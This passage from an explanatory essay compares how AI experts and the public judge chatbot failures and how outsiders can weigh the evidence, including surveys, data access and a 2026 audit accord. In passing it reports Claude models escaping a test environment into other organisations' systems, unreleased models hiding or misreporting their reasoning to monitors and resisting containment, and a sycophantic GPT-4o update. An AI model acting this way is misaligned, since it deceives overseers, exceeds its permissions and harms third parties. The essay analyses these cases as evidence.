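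An older comparison, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found larger disagreements. AI experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the 5,410 US adults surveyed in August 2024, but both groups wanted more personal control over it and worried that regulation would fall short. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that 84% of experts and 44% of the public were optimistic about AI's effect on medical care, while 69% of experts and 21% of the public were optimistic about its effect on the economy.

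These questions are about AI's effects on society, so the answers don't show which group better estimates how often a chatbot fails. A person can find a chatbot reliable and still expect it to put people out of work. Pew's Eileen Yam told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the public is willing to use AI for daily chores but has persistent worries about what it will do to society. Most people in Rainie and Anderson's poll reported generally positive experiences with chatbots, while 69% of US adults expected AI to weaken human bonds. People can also fear where AI is heading without being impressed by it now. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

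### Harms that insiders may underrate

Critics argue that insiders underrate harm to users unlike themselves. The differences in topics and products described earlier are good reasons to expect this. A laboratory employee who mostly writes code can have years of experience and still have seen few conversations like those where the worst personal harms occur.

The surveys only partly support this argument. We would expect the 40-point gap on medical care if experts pictured a doctor using AI while the public pictured a patient alone with a chatbot, but the gap could also reflect different hopes for new drugs. *A 50-Point Gap* also reports that both groups had little optimism about AI's effect on personal relationships, news and elections, so experts don't seem to overlook social harms altogether.

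A direct test would be to ask laboratory staff how often a particular failure happens to, for example, teenagers or people with limited English, and compare their estimates with usage logs. Sacher and colleagues asked about abilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and finding new jobs, so their work leaves this question open.

### Failures that experts may see first

Experts may instead see failures before other users do, because they adopt new products sooner. A failure that looks peculiar to their work may become common once others use the same tools. Axios, for example, describes heavy users running AI agents around the clock, while many doubters still think of AI as a glitchy chatbot.

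In the earlier invented example of agent runs, the expert's estimate of the failure rate, 9%, was about 20 times the overall rate, because agents made up only 2% of all use. If agents grew to 20% of use and their failure rate stayed the same, the overall rate would reach 3.7%, and the expert's estimate would be about 2.5 times too high. The estimate was therefore a useful warning of how growing agent use could raise the overall rate, even though it was a poor measure of the current one.

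Developers have already seen serious failures that ordinary users could hardly have encountered. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents.

But ordinary users don't simply repeat experts' experience later. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 65% of US adults had used a chatbot in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, so at least a fifth of these weekly users are probably new to weekly use. Half of adults without a job now use one every week, and their questions may never resemble a programmer's. Users also sometimes recognise a failure first, as they did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, about which OpenAI's testers had felt only a vague unease.

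Early warnings from experts are most credible when the failure occurs in a product that is about to become widely used and the company has no obvious way to fix it before then. They are less credible when the failure depends on a specialised task that few other people will attempt.

### Testimony about unreleased models

In the most extreme case, insiders have used models that outsiders can't try. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new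 models.

Outsiders can't check this testimony because the article doesn't name the models or tests, or give the number of runs or failures. Two dozen people are few compared with the 1,334 who answered the staff survey at Anthropic alone, so we can't tell how widely employees share the fear. The sources may have heard about the same few experiments, which would make their accounts weaker evidence than two dozen separate observations. Worried employees have more reason than others to contact a reporter, although confidentiality rules and company shares give even them a reason to keep quiet.

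An outsider should still give the report some weight. How much depends on how much more likely such a report would be if the fear were correct. If you start out thinking there is a 5% chance that the companies cannot control their strongest models, and you judge the report three times as likely if they can't as if they can, your estimate should rise to about 14%. If you think a few dozen worried employees would talk to reporters either way, your estimate should barely change.

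Companies' actions can be better evidence than what anonymous sources tell a reporter. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Delays cost money, so they suggest that managers take at least some of the risks seriously, but they aren't evidence of how often the models misbehave.

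### Who holds the better evidence

Companies have the records that could settle many of these disputes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs". Outsiders can read the companies' own analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, or study public conversations, which over-represent casual use.

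In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports researchers' complaints that companies release only the data they want the public to see. Some of these researchers built the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing collections. The conversations come from 5,000 people and 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

This collection is useful for checking what people use AI for, but it is too small for studying rare failures. At the invented example's rate of one severe failure in 1,540 conversations, it would contain about 16 severe failures, an average of 0.3 for each of the 52 models. That is too few to compare the severe failure rates of two models, even with a perfect classifier.

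*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes three ways to share more usage data. Users could donate their conversations, companies could publish transparency reports, or researchers could get data directly from companies. With donations, researchers wouldn't depend on the company's choices, but people may withhold their most embarrassing or distressing conversations. A transparency report can cover all users, but the company decides what goes in it. Direct access could avoid both problems if outsiders chose the sample and defined failure.

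Anthropic's 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR was a limited form of direct access. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. A company studying its own product might not have asked how often this happens, and the answer matters for judging how much harm a given failure rate could do. But the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and Anthropic has not yet decided whether it can expand the programme.

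The public would most trust independent experts to judge the evidence, but these experts often can't see it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts.

### What the outside audits will check

In September 2026, six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, xAI) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. A Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported in December that each company would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by then.

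As Mascellino describes the accord, companies must monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. The named risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and the external auditor assesses this independently.

Neither this description nor the list of deadlines in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, mentions measuring or publishing failure rates across users. An auditor could ask for these rates while checking the controls in deployment, but the published commitments don't require it.

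A company could pass an audit of its controls without anyone learning how often its model fails. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of dangerous medical answers, and staff fix every problem it flags. An auditor could truthfully report that the monitor and the repairs work as intended. Readers of the report still wouldn't know whether one conversation in 1,000 or one in 100,000 contained a dangerous answer.

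Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline. The companies choose and hire their own auditors, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. The audits could still improve the evidence considerably if they included an independent check of a company's classifier, as suggested earlier for usage logs.

### Six questions to ask about a claim

Until outsiders have better access, a reader can at least find out what a claim leaves open.

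1. Which failure does it concern? "Unsafe" could refer to bad medical advice or to an agent that breaks into a computer.
2. Per what unit? Ten failures mean little without the number of messages, conversations, users or runs.
3. Whose use? Look for the topics, languages and skills of the people in the sample, and for anyone the sample leaves out.
4. Which model version? The plan, the amount of reasoning and the date matter as well as the name.
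5. How did anyone notice the failures? A user's complaint, a classifier and a doctor will catch different ones.
6. Who paid? Ask also who could have prevented publication, and who gains if people believe the claim.

Two public statements from 2026, one reassuring and one alarming, show how to apply the questions. Discussing the finding about experienced users, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that "you can develop skills that make you better at getting value" from a language model. Mills's sources reported that unreleased models were "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests".

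| Question | McCrory's statement | Statement by Mills's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which failure? | A conversation that doesn't succeed | Loss of control, without a definition |
| Per what unit? | Conversations | None given |
| Whose use? | People who joined Claude at least six months earlier, compared with newer users | Company staff running tests |
| Which model version? | Claude models in use in February 2026 | Unnamed, unreleased models |
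| How did anyone notice? | Claude judged the conversations | Internal tests that outsiders haven't seen |
| Who paid? | Anthropic, which sells Claude | Axios published the report, and the companies ran the tests |

McCrory's statement has much better evidence behind it, but readers can easily overinterpret it. Axios reported that experienced users had a 10% higher success rate, without giving either group's rate. That could mean 55% instead of 50%, which is a tenth fewer failures, or 99% instead of 90%, which is nine-tenths fewer. Anthropic's report put the gap at about 5 percentage points, which rules out the larger reduction. The comparison also doesn't prove that people improved with practice, since those who found Claude unhelpful may have stopped using it. And because it counts all unsuccessful conversations together, it doesn't show how often rare, severe failures happen.

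The alarming statement can't be used to estimate how often the chatbots now on sale fail, because it concerns different models in different conditions. It could still justify holding back a release while someone investigates, since a single loss of control might do great harm. For outsiders to test it, the companies would have to publish their definition of losing control, the number of runs and the number in which it happened, and let an independent evaluator repeat the experiments.
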